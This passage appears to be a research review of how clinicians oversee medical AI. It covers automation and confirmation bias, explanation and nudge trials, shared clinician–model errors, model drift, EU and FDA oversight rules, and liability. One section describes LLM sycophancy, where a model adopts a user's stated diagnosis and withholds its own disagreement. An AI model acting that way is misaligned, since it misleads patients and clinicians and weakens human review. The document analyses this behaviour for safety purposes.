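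The comparison by experience is especially uncertain because there were only two radiologists at each level. When advice came first, the least experienced pair followed it in 25 of 60 readings of altered cases (41.7%), and the most experienced pair in 18 of 60 (30.0%). One unusually trusting radiologist could produce that difference.

### Nurses and other staff

Most experiments have tested physicians, although nurses receive many of the alerts in a hospital. Jackson and colleagues found that nurses took part in only three of the 45 studies they examined. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* notes that no comparable experiment has given sonographers, who perform ultrasound scans, deliberately wrong AI suggestions during live scanning.

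For *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses (2026) recruited 59 nurses and nine physicians online. Each participant read 21 short, invented cases with an LLM's diagnosis and recommendation, and accepted or rejected the recommendation. Ten recommendations were right and 11 were deliberately wrong. After each decision, participants learned whether the recommendation had been correct, and gained or lost points accordingly.

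They accepted 374 of 748 wrong recommendations (50%) and rejected 112 of 680 correct ones (16.5%). Overall, they were right 66% of the time, compared with 52% if they had rejected every recommendation, so they had some ability to tell good advice from bad.

Participants also rated their trust in wrong recommendations about 0.8 points lower on a seven-point scale, after adjustment for other factors, but they still accepted half of these recommendations. A hospital whose nurses report scepticism about a tool in a survey therefore cannot assume that they will reject its errors.

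Telling participants about errors had no obvious effect on how often they accepted recommendations. The fifth recommendation was the first wrong one, and 28 of the 68 participants accepted it. Later wrong recommendations were accepted more often on average, although the cases differed and some may have been harder to judge.

The same rates would have different consequences with a more accurate model. If 50 of 1,000 recommendations were wrong, reviewers who behaved like these participants would catch 25 of the errors and miss the other 25. They would also reject about 156 correct recommendations, or about six for each error they caught. In practice, people would probably reject less advice from a model that was usually right, which would reduce the unnecessary rejections but might also let more errors through.

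The study is a pilot, and its participants came from a paid survey panel that did not verify their professional licences. Judging a complete diagnosis from a short text is also unlike most nursing work, in which a nurse can examine the patient or call a physician. The study's figure of one half is therefore a poor estimate of how often nurses on a ward accept a wrong alert.

### Whether explanations help

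If reviewers follow wrong advice because they cannot see where it came from, an explanation might help them judge it. In the Milan study, adding heatmaps roughly halved errors. The share of cases in which radiologists followed altered advice fell from 36.1% to 17.8% when the advice came before their own decision, and from 33.9% to 17.2% when it came after.

The real improvement may be smaller. After adjustment for other factors, the odds of following first-shown advice fell by 44%, compared with about 62% in the raw counts. A 44% reduction in the odds would lower the rate from 36% to roughly 24%, not to the 18% in the raw counts.

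Every radiologist also saw the heatmaps last, after reading the same examinations twice and working with the faulty advice once. They may therefore have improved through practice or grown more suspicious of the advice. A trial that randomised the order could separate these effects from the effect of the heatmaps.

The test may also have made errors easier to spot than they would be in practice, because the researchers altered the ratings by hand but the heatmaps came from the model. If a heatmap still reflected the model's original rating, the mismatch could have alerted the radiologist. When a model makes its own mistake, its heatmap reflects the same faulty analysis and may offer no such clue. Pesapane warns in *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?* that a heatmap shows where the model found something, not why, and can make a wrong assessment more convincing.

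Other studies of explanations have had mixed results. In the review by Jackson and colleagues, 13 studies measured how explanations affected clinicians' performance with AI. Performance improved in five, did not change in six and worsened in two. One of the six was a 2023 trial by Jabbour and colleagues that used written cases of hospital patients. In three studies, explanations increased the harm from wrong advice. In two others, explanations of wrong advice reduced clinicians' trust in the AI.

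The experiment by Xu and colleagues suggests one reason for the disagreement. The table shows how much accuracy changed, in percentage points, among members of the public given different kinds of explanation.

| Shown with the prediction | When the model was right | When the model was wrong | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence only | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| Heatmap | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
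| Explanation written by an LLM | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

The gain from correct advice and the loss from wrong advice both increase with each row down the table. The loss is 1.6 to 1.7 times the gain in every row, so the explanations seem to have made people follow the model more without making them better at recognising its mistakes. The LLM's explanations rarely described features that were not there. More often, they presented an ambiguous feature, such as a slightly uneven border, as a sign of cancer.

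Xu and colleagues also tested 153 primary care physicians on a harder task, naming a skin disease from a photograph. Wrong advice from the model hardly changed the physicians' accuracy, whichever type of explanation came with it. The researchers conclude that the physicians were resilient to the model's errors. Zewe's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* also reports that incorrect advice did not mislead clinicians.

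The data don't support a conclusion that strong. Working alone, the physicians' first choice was correct for only 11.5% of images, and wrong advice cannot reduce accuracy on an image the physician would have got wrong anyway. Each physician saw about 2.5 images with wrong advice, so at that success rate the whole group would have given only about 44 correct answers that the advice could have changed.

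The physicians also made limited use of good advice. The model was right about 79% of the time, but after seeing its advice they ranked the correct disease first for only about 33% of images. They included it in their top three for about 60%, which suggests that many added the model's answer below their own. This is a sensible way to treat an uncertain second opinion, but it doesn't require them to recognise when the model is wrong.

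A comparison with 320 medical students who did the same task is better evidence that expertise helps. The students relied on the model more than the physicians did, whether it was right or wrong.

Explanations from an LLM raised the physicians' accuracy by 17.7 points, the smallest improvement of the four types. This was 8.1 points less than the improvement from the prediction alone, but the confidence interval for that difference runs from 20.7 points worse to 4.4 points better, so physicians may have done equally well with both. The LLM's explanations helped physicians judge their own answers. The correlation between their confidence and accuracy was 0.49 with these explanations and 0.08 without AI.

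### Making a decision before seeing the advice

Pesapane tells trainees to form their own reading before opening the AI output, and calls this the easiest protection against anchoring on someone else's answer. In his own study, the order made little difference. Radiologists followed wrong advice in 65 readings when they saw it first and in 61 when they saw it after forming their own reading.

Xu and colleagues found some benefit in withholding the model's advice at first. Among physicians who received LLM explanations, showing the advice first raised by 19 percentage points the share classed as deferential, meaning those who answered correctly only when the model was right. However, final accuracy did not differ significantly with the order, and Jackson and colleagues cite one study in which clinicians performed better when they saw the advice first.

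Reading the case before seeing the model's advice may still be worthwhile because, if the software saves the reviewer's initial decision, the hospital can count how often the advice corrected a mistake and how often it overturned a correct answer. A first reading protects less when the reviewer and the model make the same mistake, since clinicians can come to rely more on a model when it agrees with them.

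### Accuracy ratings from other models

Explanations give reviewers more to evaluate. Another approach is to tell them which recommendations most need checking. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) reports a second randomised trial, which tested this approach with 72 physicians trained in AI. Each physician assessed six cases and could consult ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations, three of which contained planted errors.

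One group saw only the recommendations. The other group also saw two cues. The first was ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, included to give them realistic expectations. The second was a rating for each recommendation, shown as a number and a traffic light, which averaged three assessments by LLMs from different families. Physicians who saw these cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% CI 1.4 to 13.9).

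The gain is about half the 14-point difference between groups in the first trial, but the two trials cannot establish what share of the harm cues remove, because they used different LLMs and neither had a group without AI. The interval is also wide enough that the benefit could be trivial or large. One group received both cues and the other received neither, so the trial cannot show whether the general accuracy figure contributed to the gain.

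The case-by-case rating probably mattered more, since a single benchmark score doesn't show which three recommendations are wrong. If so, the other three LLMs took over much of the checking from the physician. That could help in a busy clinic if those LLMs can detect the errors that occur in practice.

The researchers planted the errors in ChatGPT's recommendations, so other LLMs had no particular reason to make the same mistakes and may have found them unusually easy to detect. ChatGPT's own mistakes may come from gaps or misleading patterns in medical text that other LLMs also learned from. If all the models made the same mistake, the physician would see a green light beside the wrong recommendation.

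## Confirmation bias: failing to check when the model agrees

Confirmation bias is the tendency to seek, accept and give weight to information that fits what one already believes. It can lead a reviewer to accept a model's mistake because it matches their own, or to dismiss correct advice because it contradicts their view. A wrong recommendation is especially hard to question for a physician who had already reached the same diagnosis, because there is no disagreement to prompt a second look.

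### From number puzzles to psychiatric diagnosis

In a well-known 1960 experiment, the psychologist Peter Wason told people that the numbers 2, 4, 6 followed a rule. He asked them to discover it by proposing other sets of three, and told them whether each set fitted. Many guessed "even numbers going up by two" and proposed sets such as 8, 10, 12. These all fitted, so their confidence grew, but the rule was any three numbers in increasing order. Proposing 1, 2, 3 would have exposed the mistake, because that set fitted Wason's rule but not theirs.

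*Confirmation Bias* (Nickerson, 1998) reviewed the research and defined the bias broadly, to include biased interpretation of evidence as well as a biased search for it. *What's the Difference?* (Röthlingshöfer, Löffler and colleagues, 2026) lists four conditions that strengthen the bias on Nickerson's account: a firm commitment to the first belief, ambiguous evidence, a source that seems credible, and a wish to reach a particular conclusion. At least the first three apply when a clinician reads a model's output after forming an opinion about an unclear scan.

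In a 2011 experiment reported in *Confirmation bias*, Mendel, Traut-Mattausch and colleagues tested whether psychiatrists search for evidence in this way. They gave 75 psychiatrists and a group of medical students a case that seemed to be depression but was Alzheimer's disease. According to NEJM's summary, participants chose a preliminary diagnosis and could then read up to 12 more items of information, with headings divided evenly between the two diseases.

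*Experts’ Failure to Consider the Negative Predictive Power of Symptom Validity Tests* reports that only 13% of the psychiatrists chose mainly items that supported their first diagnosis, and 30% of this group reached the right diagnosis. Of the 44% who searched evenly, 53% were right, and of the 43% who looked mainly for contrary evidence, 73% were right.

A one-sided search was therefore associated with more errors, but it does not account for most of them. By these figures, about 41% of the psychiatrists reached the wrong diagnosis, and only about a fifth of those had searched for confirmation. The confirming group also had only about ten people, who may have searched this way because they were already the most convinced.

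Clinicians look more one-sided when they have to think of their own questions. In *On the use of positive test strategies*, 83 clinical psychologists and psychiatrists wrote far more questions that would confirm their first impression than ones that would refute it. A question that a clinician expects to confirm depression can still get an unexpected answer, so favoring such questions is not always a fault.

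Estimates of how often confirmation bias occurs vary widely. *Automated detection of heuristics and biases among pathologists in a computer-based system* detected it in 0.7% of wrong diagnoses, while *Cognitive biases in clinical decision-making in prehospital critical care* cites a study that found it in 55.6% of cases where patients were moved up to intensive care. The studies counted different things, so neither figure is a general rate.

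### Telling it apart from automation bias and anchoring

Suppose a doctor sees a breathless patient with a cough and a slight fever, and suspects pneumonia. A model labels the chest X-ray as pneumonia too. The doctor prescribes antibiotics and does not order the scan that would have shown the real cause, a blood clot in the lung.

This is confirmation bias if the doctor stopped looking for evidence against pneumonia because the model agreed. It is automation bias if the doctor had no firm opinion, or suspected a clot, and adopted pneumonia because of the model. It is anchoring if the doctor stuck so firmly to an early impression, perhaps from a triage note reading "pneumonia?", that they would have settled on pneumonia with or without the model.

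Automation bias and confirmation bias both discourage further checks when the model agrees with the doctor, but they have opposite effects when it disagrees. If the model had flagged a clot, automation bias would have pushed the doctor towards accepting the suggestion, and confirmation bias towards explaining it away, perhaps by pointing to the fever.

Martínez and Martínez (2026), in *Distinguishing anchoring from confirmation bias in diagnostic vignette studies*, explain that even a meaningless anchor, such as an arbitrary number, can shift a person's estimate, whereas confirmation bias needs a hypothesis that guides what the person looks for next. They argue that researchers can separate the two only by recording the clinician's diagnosis before introducing the information that might sway it. Knowing which tests the clinician orders afterwards also helps. If a hospital record contains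 only the final diagnosis of pneumonia and the model's matching output, researchers cannot tell from it which bias, if any, affected the diagnosis.

Recording a first diagnosis makes the bias easier to study but does not remove it. The radiologists in Pesapane's study followed wrong advice about as often after an independent reading as before one. Knowing about the bias may not help much either. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* reports that debiasing procedures had failed to reduce diagnostic error in other specialties.

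### Three ways to end up with the wrong diagnosis

Rosenbacke (2025), in *Cognitive Challenges in Human-AI Collaboration*, distinguishes three errors that clinicians can make when using a model: rejecting correct advice, giving up a correct diagnosis for wrong advice, and keeping a wrong diagnosis that the model supports. Rosenbacke calls the last error false confirmation.

Rosenbacke asked 11 physicians from three Swedish hospitals to judge which of ten children were at risk of repeated ear infections, using seven risk factors such as heredity and exposure to daycare. The physicians first answered alone, then saw a model's answer, and finally saw which factors had most influenced it, and they could change their answers at each stage. Rosenbacke had set up the model to be right about only six of the ten children.

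The model's answer matched the physician's first answer in 59 of the 110 judgements, and no physician changed their answer in those cases. One explained, "I don't change where I'm already correct". In the other 51, physicians changed their answer 15 times. They did so after 29% of the model's correct challenges and 30% of its wrong ones, so at this stage they showed no ability to tell the two apart.

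The table counts the errors after each stage, according to each physician's original diagnosis.

| Error | After the model's answer | After the explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer despite correct advice | 22 | 14 |
| Correct answer given up for wrong advice | 6 | 10 |
| Wrong from the start, with the model's support | 24 | 23 |
| Total, out of 110 | 52 | 47 |

Rosenbacke attributes about two-thirds of errors (29 of the 47 in the last column) to false confirmation. But that count includes six judgements in which the physician had been right until the model's answer changed their mind. In those cases, the explanation supported an error that the model had introduced. Without those six, the share is 23 of 47, or about half.

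Even that share overstates the harm from confirmation, because all 23 judgements were wrong before the physicians saw any advice, whereas the ten in the row above were new errors. At worst, the model's agreement stopped physicians from reconsidering. The experiment cannot show how often that happened, because no group judged the cases a second time without a model. Rosenbacke acknowledges that these errors would probably have occurred anyway.

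The design also made shared errors common. The physicians working alone answered a yes-or-no question correctly half the time, and the model was wrong for 40% of the children. Both were wrong in 24 of 110 judgements, close to the 22 (20%) expected if their errors were unrelated.

The experiment is more informative about why physicians reject correct advice. The model's explanation persuaded them when it fitted what they already thought plausible. For one child, only three of the 11 physicians were right at first, but all 11 were right after reading the explanation, which emphasised daycare. Many had been unsure, and one remembered a daughter whose infections had returned with daycare. For another child, the model was also correct, but the physicians were surer of themselves and found its reasoning strange. Two were right at first and three at the end.

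Rosenbacke also reanalysed a larger German study, in which 109 clinicians diagnosed melanoma with a model that was right about 80% of the time. Their accuracy rose from 66.2% alone to 73.2% with explained advice. Rosenbacke gives the share of diagnoses lost to false confirmation as 6.7% in one place and 9% in another. If the clinicians' errors were unrelated to the model's, the share would be about 6.6%. False confirmation made up about a quarter or a third of the remaining errors, depending on which figure is right, far less than in the Swedish experiment.

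The German clinicians also rated their trust in each piece of explained advice. When their trust was high, they changed only 2.3% of the wrong diagnoses that the model supported. When it was low, they changed half of them. But they then also abandoned 40.5% of the correct diagnoses that the model supported, so doubt made them change their minds more often without making them much better at knowing when to. The low-trust cases were also harder, and clinicians working alone got them right only 52.6% of the time.

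### How much agreement is worth

It is often reasonable to become more confident when a model agrees. Suppose a model is wrong in 10% of cases and a clinician in 15%, and both are wrong in 5%. The diagnosis is a yes-or-no question, so when both are wrong they give the same answer. Among 1,000 patients:

| | Model right | Model wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinician right | 800 | 50 | 850 |
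| Clinician wrong | 100 | 50 | 150 |
| Total | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |

The clinician and the model agree about 850 patients and are wrong about 50 of them, or 5.9%. The clinician's usual error rate is 15%, so agreement is evidence that the clinician is right, but it is a mistake to assume that agreement rules out error.

Now suppose clinicians never revisit a diagnosis that the model supports. When it disagrees, they give way to a third of its wrong challenges and 60% of its right ones. The number of wrong final diagnoses is

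50 + (1/3 × 50) + (0.4 × 100) ≈ 107

or 10.7%. That is better than the clinician's 15% alone, though slightly worse than the model's 10%. Nearly half of the errors, 50 of 107, are false confirmations that nobody ever questioned. If clinicians learned to resolve every disagreement correctly, those 50 would remain.

More generally, let *m* be the model's error rate, *c* the clinician's and *j* the rate at which both are wrong. If clinicians give way to a share *w* of wrong challenges and a share *r* of right ones, then

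final error = *j* + *w* × (*m* − *j*) + (1 − *r*) × (*c* − *j*)

A hospital cannot work out *j* from the separate error rates of its model and its clinicians. If the errors in the example were unrelated, both would be wrong in only 1.5% of cases. The final error would fall only slightly, from 10.7% to 9.7%, but the share of errors that nobody questioned would fall from 47% to 15%.

A more accurate model does not necessarily share fewer errors with clinicians. If developers cut the model's error rate from 10% to 6% by fixing only mistakes that clinicians did not share, the final error rate would fall to 9.3%, but more than half of the remaining errors would be false confirmations.

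*AI and XAI second opinion* describes a dispute in the *Journal of Medical Ethics* over using AI as a second opinion. Kempt and Nagel accept AI in this role unless its conclusion differs significantly from the physician's, while Jongsma and Sand want a second human opinion even when the AI agrees with the physician.

In the example, a second doctor who was always right would prevent 57 errors by reviewing the 150 disagreements, or one for every two or three patients. Reviewing the 850 agreements as well would prevent another 50, or one for every 17 patients. Reviewing agreements could be worthwhile for a suspected melanoma but not for a mild ear infection. Real second doctors also make mistakes, and if they tend to make the same ones, the extra reviews would prevent fewer errors.

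### Do people prefer advice that agrees with them?

Bashkirova and Krpan (2024), in *Confirmation bias in AI-assisted decision-making*, asked mental health professionals and psychology students to assess written descriptions of patients, then showed them recommendations from a mock AI system. Participants trusted a recommendation more, and were more inclined to accept it, when it matched their first diagnosis. Those who claimed more expertise were more sceptical of recommendations that did not match.

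Some of this preference may be sensible. In the 1,000-patient example, the model is right in 94% of the cases where it agrees with the clinician and 67% of the cases where it disagrees, so a clinician should trust it more when it agrees. Experts who know they are usually right also have good reason to doubt a model that contradicts them. But the scepticism in this study was correlated with claimed expertise, which is not the same as accuracy.

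Bashkirova and Krpan suggest that practitioners may be able to correct a faulty model, but question whether a debiased model could correct practitioners' biases. The resistance that protects clinicians from a model's bad advice also blocks its good advice.

Röthlingshöfer and colleagues ran a more controlled test with 81 members of the public. Each participant read eight descriptions of symptoms, chose one of three diagnoses for each and rated their confidence from 1 to 7. They then heard a recorded AI recommendation, which the researchers had arranged to support the participant's choice in four randomly chosen cases and contradict it in the other four. Agreement was therefore not simply a sign of an easier case.

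| | AI agreed | AI disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| Changed their diagnosis | 1.2% | 45.7% |
| Average confidence before and after | 4.46 to 5.42 | 4.42 to 4.34 |
| Average time to final decision | 2.7 seconds | 6.0 seconds |

Automation bias alone could explain the first row, since people who always follow an AI change their answer only when it disagrees. Röthlingshöfer and colleagues argue that the other rows also suggest confirmation bias, because agreement raised confidence by almost one point while disagreement barely lowered it.

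The small average fall in confidence combines two different reactions. People who kept their diagnosis despite the contradiction became 0.36 points less confident. Those who switched were slightly more confident in the new diagnosis than they had been in the old one. The reaction to agreement was still larger than either, so the researchers' argument is reasonably well supported.

The decision times are the closest measure of whether people stop searching when the AI agrees. People took less than half as long when it agreed, although part of the difference must be the time needed to weigh a new option. The participants were mostly under 35 and had no patient to examine, and the researchers did not score any diagnosis as correct. The results therefore show how agreement affects confidence and speed in untrained people, not how many errors it causes among clinicians.

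### Pathologists and a model that shares their error

In *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right*, Rosbach, Kießig and colleagues (2024) asked 28 pathology experts, 25 of them fully qualified pathologists, to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images, a familiar task for them. A genetic test needs enough tumour DNA, so if a pathologist overestimates this percentage, the laboratory may test an unsuitable sample and get a falsely negative result.

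The experts assessed every image alone and then, after a two-week break, with a real model's estimate. The model was highly accurate on about half of the images. In each round, the experts worked against a ten-second timer for half of the images.

For their main comparison, the researchers kept only cases in which the expert's first and final estimates were both more than five percentage points off. In 78 of these, the model's estimate was within 15 points of the expert's first one and wrong in the same direction. In another 139, it was further away. For each group, the researchers fitted the equation

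final estimate = constant + *a* × first estimate + *b* × model's estimate

When the model's estimate was close to the expert's own error, the model's weight, *b*, was 0.60 and the weight of the expert's first estimate, *a*, was 0.25. When the model's estimate was further away, *b* was 0.43 and *a* was 0.47. Rosbach and colleagues conclude that experts gave more weight to a model that shared their mistake.

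The difference between the weights of 0.60 and 0.43 could easily be due to chance. Their standard errors were 0.17 and 0.06, so the difference of 0.17 has a standard error of about 0.18. The 0.60 weight is imprecise partly because it is hard to tell which of two similar numbers an expert followed.

Selecting cases by their final error could also have created a difference where none existed. Suppose experts follow the model exactly half the time, however close it is to their own estimate. In 100 cases, the expert's first estimate is wrong and far from the model's, which is right. The 50 experts who follow the model end up right, so the analysis drops them and keeps the 50 who ignored it. In another 100 cases, the expert and the model make nearly the same error. The final estimate is wrong whichever one the expert follows, so all 100 cases stay in. In the selected cases, experts therefore appear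 to follow the model half the time when it is close to their estimate and never when it is far away.

Experts would then appear to follow the model in half of the close cases and none of the distant ones, although they had treated both alike. In the actual study, this effect would be weaker because the distant group also included cases in which the model was wrong, but it would still push the result in the direction that Rosbach and colleagues reported.

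In another of their analyses, the further the model's estimate was from the expert's first one, the further the final estimate was from the model's. Each extra point of initial distance was associated with about 0.61 points of final distance. But an expert who always moved 39% of the way towards the model would produce the same pattern without any preference for agreement. The researchers compared the weights because they recognised this problem. The link was also nearly as strong, at 0.52, among final estimates that were accurate, so it is not specific to shared errors.

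Time pressure had a clearer effect. On a scale from 0 (ignoring the model) to 1 (adopting its estimate), average reliance rose from 0.49 without the timer to 0.55 with it. The link between the starting and final distances weakened from 0.65 to 0.56. Rosbach and colleagues suggest that automation bias took over from confirmation bias when experts were hurried.

A simpler explanation is that both changes reflect the same behaviour. An expert who moves 35% of the way towards the model leaves 65% of the distance, and one who moves 44% of the way leaves 56%, so greater reliance automatically weakens the link. The study is better evidence that hurried experts rely more on a model than that they favour one that shares their errors.

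Experts were also more confident in their wrong final estimates when the model's estimate had been close to their first one (3.87 on a five-point scale) than when it had not (3.24). This fits with false reassurance and resembles the result among the public. But Rosbach and colleagues did not randomize whether the model agreed, so the experts may have felt surer about those images from the start.

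### Why a model and a clinician make the same mistakes

In the 1,000-patient example, the clinician and the model were both wrong in 5% of cases, more than three times the rate expected if their errors were unrelated. Some overlap is likely in any hospital, because blurred scans and early-stage disease are hard for both to assess. Training a model on labels from clinicians can increase the overlap.

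Suppose radiologists often miss pneumonia that lies behind the heart, and report those X-rays as normal. A model trained on their reports learns to label such X-rays normal too. When a radiologist later misses another such case, the model will probably agree.

Testing the model against the same kind of report would not reveal the problem, because the wrong label would match both wrong answers. If the labels were wrong for all 50 shared errors in the example and right in every other case, the hospital would count 57 wrong final diagnoses instead of 107. Training on more reports of the same kind would only reinforce the model's mistake. Biopsies, later scans and patients' outcomes are better labels because they do not depend on the original reading.

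The first Epic Sepsis Model had a similar weakness. Its definition of sepsis depended partly on what clinicians did, so patients whose sepsis the staff had overlooked could appear in its training data as patients without sepsis. A second opinion would be most useful for these patients.

An LLM can pick up a clinician's error more directly, from the question. A doctor who asks which antibiotic suits a patient's pneumonia has already supplied the diagnosis, and the LLM may recommend a drug without addressing whether the patient has pneumonia. Researchers use the term sycophancy for an LLM's tendency to go along with its user. Training can encourage it, because developers tune LLMs partly on people's ratings, and people tend to like answers that agree with them.

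The frontier models that described missing images in the MIRAGE tests also accepted a false premise, but a simpler one than a mistaken diagnosis, which may be plausible and partly supported by the patient's symptoms.

The joint-error example shows how much sycophancy could matter. Suppose the clinician states a diagnosis first, and the LLM adopts it in half of the cases where it would otherwise have disagreed. Of the 100 errors that the LLM could have challenged, 50 now get its support, so false confirmations double from 50 to 100. The LLM also drops half of its 50 wrong challenges, which helps a little. If clinicians respond to the remaining challenges as before, the number of wrong final diagnoses is

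100 + (1/3 × 25) + (0.4 × 50) ≈ 128

The error rate rises from 10.7% to 12.8%, and nearly four-fifths of the errors are now false confirmations. The LLM's medical knowledge is unchanged, but fewer of its disagreements reach the clinician.

A clinician can reduce this risk by describing the symptoms and test results without naming the suspected diagnosis, then comparing the LLM's diagnosis with their own. That is harder with a tool such as AI Consult, which comments on the diagnosis the clinician has typed. Its developers could have the LLM suggest a diagnosis from the history alone before it receives the clinician's. However, the history may already be one-sided if the clinician asked only about symptoms of the suspected disease.

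## Whether human review can be relied on as the safeguard

Hospitals that require a clinician to approve a model's output expect the clinician to catch its serious errors. In the arrangement that *Clinical AI in Radiology* describes, qualified staff correct the output before it influences care, and the radiologist remains responsible for the final reading. This can only work if four things are true:

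- The reviewer has information that does not come from the model.
- The reviewer has time to use it.
- The reviewer can recognise a wrong output.
- The reviewer has the authority to reject it.

A human reviewer's main advantage is having information that the AI doesn't. A nurse can see that a patient looks worse than the numbers indicate, and a doctor can ask about a symptom that nobody recorded. *Integrating trust into artificial intelligence for medicine* gives this situational awareness and clinical experience as the reason AI cannot currently replace clinicians.

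The reviewer needs all four at once to catch an error. If each held independently for 90% of a model's errors, the reviewer would catch about 66% of them (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9).

### What the rules require

The World Health Organization's guidance on large multimodal models, published in January 2024, calls for human autonomy and oversight but is not binding. In the United States, the FDA mainly sets expectations for the software. The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* quotes FDA guidance that recommendations should come with enough information for clinicians to "review the basis for each recommendation and apply their own judgment". The FDA regulates products, not the practice of medicine, so the guidance does not ensure that anyone carries out the review.

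The European Union's AI Act makes human oversight a legal duty. *The EU AI Act*, a compliance guide for healthcare facilities, explains that hospitals must appoint qualified people to supervise each high-risk system. These people need the authority and technical means to adapt the system or switch it off.

However, the duty does not yet apply to most medical AI. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, an amendment that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed it to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, which includes most AI-enabled medical devices. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives 2 December 2027 as the new date for stand-alone high-risk systems. Until the duty applies, the main European law on AI-enabled medical devices is the Medical Device Regulation, which, according to *The AI Act and the MDR post-market requirements for semiautonomous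 AI SaMD*, has no specific requirement for human oversight.

European data protection law gives patients a right to human intervention only when a decision rests entirely on automated processing. *A health-conformant reading of the GDPR's right* explains that this right no longer applies once a person takes part in the decision at an earlier stage. It would therefore normally not apply when a hospital has a clinician approve each output.

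Requiring a "human in the loop" does not guarantee a careful check. *Augmentation or erosion?* observes that a clinician can satisfy the requirement by countersigning a recommendation without examining it.

### What one clinician can notice

Even a careful reviewer sees one patient at a time, while drift appears in rates across many patients. In the sepsis example, halving the number of patients with sepsis reduced the share of correct alarms from 38% to 22%. A clinician who reviews 20 alarms should expect 7 or 8 to be right before the change and 4 or 5 after it.

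Chance can easily produce a gap of that size. Before the change, about 18% of batches of 20 alarms would contain five or fewer correct ones. After it, about 14% would still contain seven or more. A clinician could miss the change, or suspect one that had not happened.

An 80% chance of detecting the fall would require about 75 alarms with known outcomes. The hospital in the example generates that many in roughly 600 admissions, but they are spread over many clinicians and shifts, and a clinician who has gone home may never learn which flagged patients had sepsis.

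Missed patients are even harder to notice because they trigger no alarm for anyone to review. If the model's sensitivity fell to 70%, with sepsis as common as it was originally, the 210 missed patients would be among about 8,600 who triggered no alarm. A reviewer would have to examine about 41 of these 8,600 to find one missed case, which would take nearly seven hours at ten minutes a patient. Ordinary care would still catch many of the missed cases, as it did before the hospital had a model, unless staff took the absence of an alarm as reassurance.

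### When the model gets worse

The joint-error example from the discussion of confirmation bias can show how much a reviewer protects against a failing model. The model was wrong for 10% of patients and the clinician for 15%, including 5% for whom both were wrong. Clinicians changed a correct diagnosis to match the model's wrong one a third of the time, and changed a wrong diagnosis to match the model's correct one 60% of the time. After review, 10.7% of final diagnoses were wrong.

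Suppose drift doubles the model's error rate to 20% and the rate of shared errors to 10%, while clinicians respond to disagreement as before. The final error rate is then

0.10 + (1/3 × 0.10) + (0.4 × 0.05) ≈ 0.153

or 15.3%. Review still does some good, since the model alone would be wrong for 20% of patients. But the clinician alone would be wrong for 15%, so the hospital now gets no benefit from having the model.

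| Per 1,000 patients | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Model wrong | 100 | 200 |
| Clinician wrong when working alone | 150 | 150 |
| Both wrong | 50 | 100 |
| Clinician and model agree | 850 | 850 |
| Wrong final diagnoses | 107 | 153 |

The clinician and the model still agree on 850 of every 1,000 patients. They used to both be right on 800 and both be wrong on 50, and now they are both right on 750 and both wrong on 100. Agreement stays the same whenever half of the model's new errors fall on patients the clinician also gets wrong. A hospital that tracked disagreements would count 150 per 1,000 patients in both periods and conclude that nothing had changed. Clinicians would even change their diagnoses less often, about 63 times per 1,000 patients instead of 77.

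The calculation assumes that clinicians do not become more suspicious as the model gets worse. Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*. With a model's help, 30 physicians and 18 final-year medical students classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal. The researchers told them that the model had been 96% accurate in validation, but it was right for 90% of the first ten recordings, 60% of the next ten, 50% of the third ten and none of the last ten.

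Participants' accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. As in the calculation, from the second block onwards they did better than the model but worse than people working without it. In the last block, every recommendation was wrong, and participants failed to reject it about four times in ten. The researchers had also paired the sound with a picture of a different recording in that block, as a further sign that something was broken.

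Only six of the 48 participants mentioned afterwards, without prompting, that the model had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly about changes in the system, 18 said they had noticed it. Half of the participants had to record their own answer before seeing the model's, but this did not protect them, as they scored 52% in the last block, compared with 65% for those who saw the advice first.

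The participants who answered first also became less confident in their initial answers as the model got worse, although those answers stayed about as accurate. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that these participants doubted themselves instead of the model.

A real model would probably decline over months, not over 40 recordings. That could make the decline harder to notice, because each week would resemble the last. Unlike the participants, however, clinicians on a ward can examine the patient and sometimes find out whether the model was right.

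### Time, authority and liability

Critics of clinician review argue that most clinicians cannot provide the review hospitals ask of them. Clinicians may care for several patients at once and make hundreds of decisions a day, as *The Current Status and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence in Bladder Cancer* notes, and most have little training in how the models work.

Formal authority to reject an output may not help much either. In the *BMJ*, Toro-Tobon gives the example of a clinician who judges a thyroid nodule to be a harmless cyst, while an AI tool flags it as highly suspicious. If the clinician accepts the output, the patient may have an unnecessary biopsy. If the clinician overrides it, they have to document the decision and reassure the patient, and they may be liable for a delayed diagnosis if the tool turns out to be right. Following the tool is easier, even for a clinician who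 is fairly sure it is wrong. Toro-Tobon argues that requiring review moves responsibility for safety from developers to doctors.

Courts judge negligence against customary care, and the use of AI is not yet customary. *Augmentation or erosion?* explains that clinicians may therefore be liable for a misdiagnosis if they follow a wrong AI recommendation, and for ignoring available information if they reject a correct one. The review cites a September 2026 opinion article by Sokol, which reports the first negligence claims against England's National Health Service in which AI may have played a part.

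In *Clinicians in the Loop of Medical AI*, Price (2026) divides the work of keeping medical AI safe among central bodies such as the FDA, the hospital, and the individual clinician. Some hospitals, particularly small or poorly funded ones, lack the staff to test models, so more of the work falls to clinicians, whom Price considers poorly prepared for it. In the short term, according to The Regulatory Review, Price wants hospitals to give reviewers a clear and limited task, with training and support. In the long term, regulators would test AI systems as tools that must work with little supervision, and experts would audit random samples of their output.

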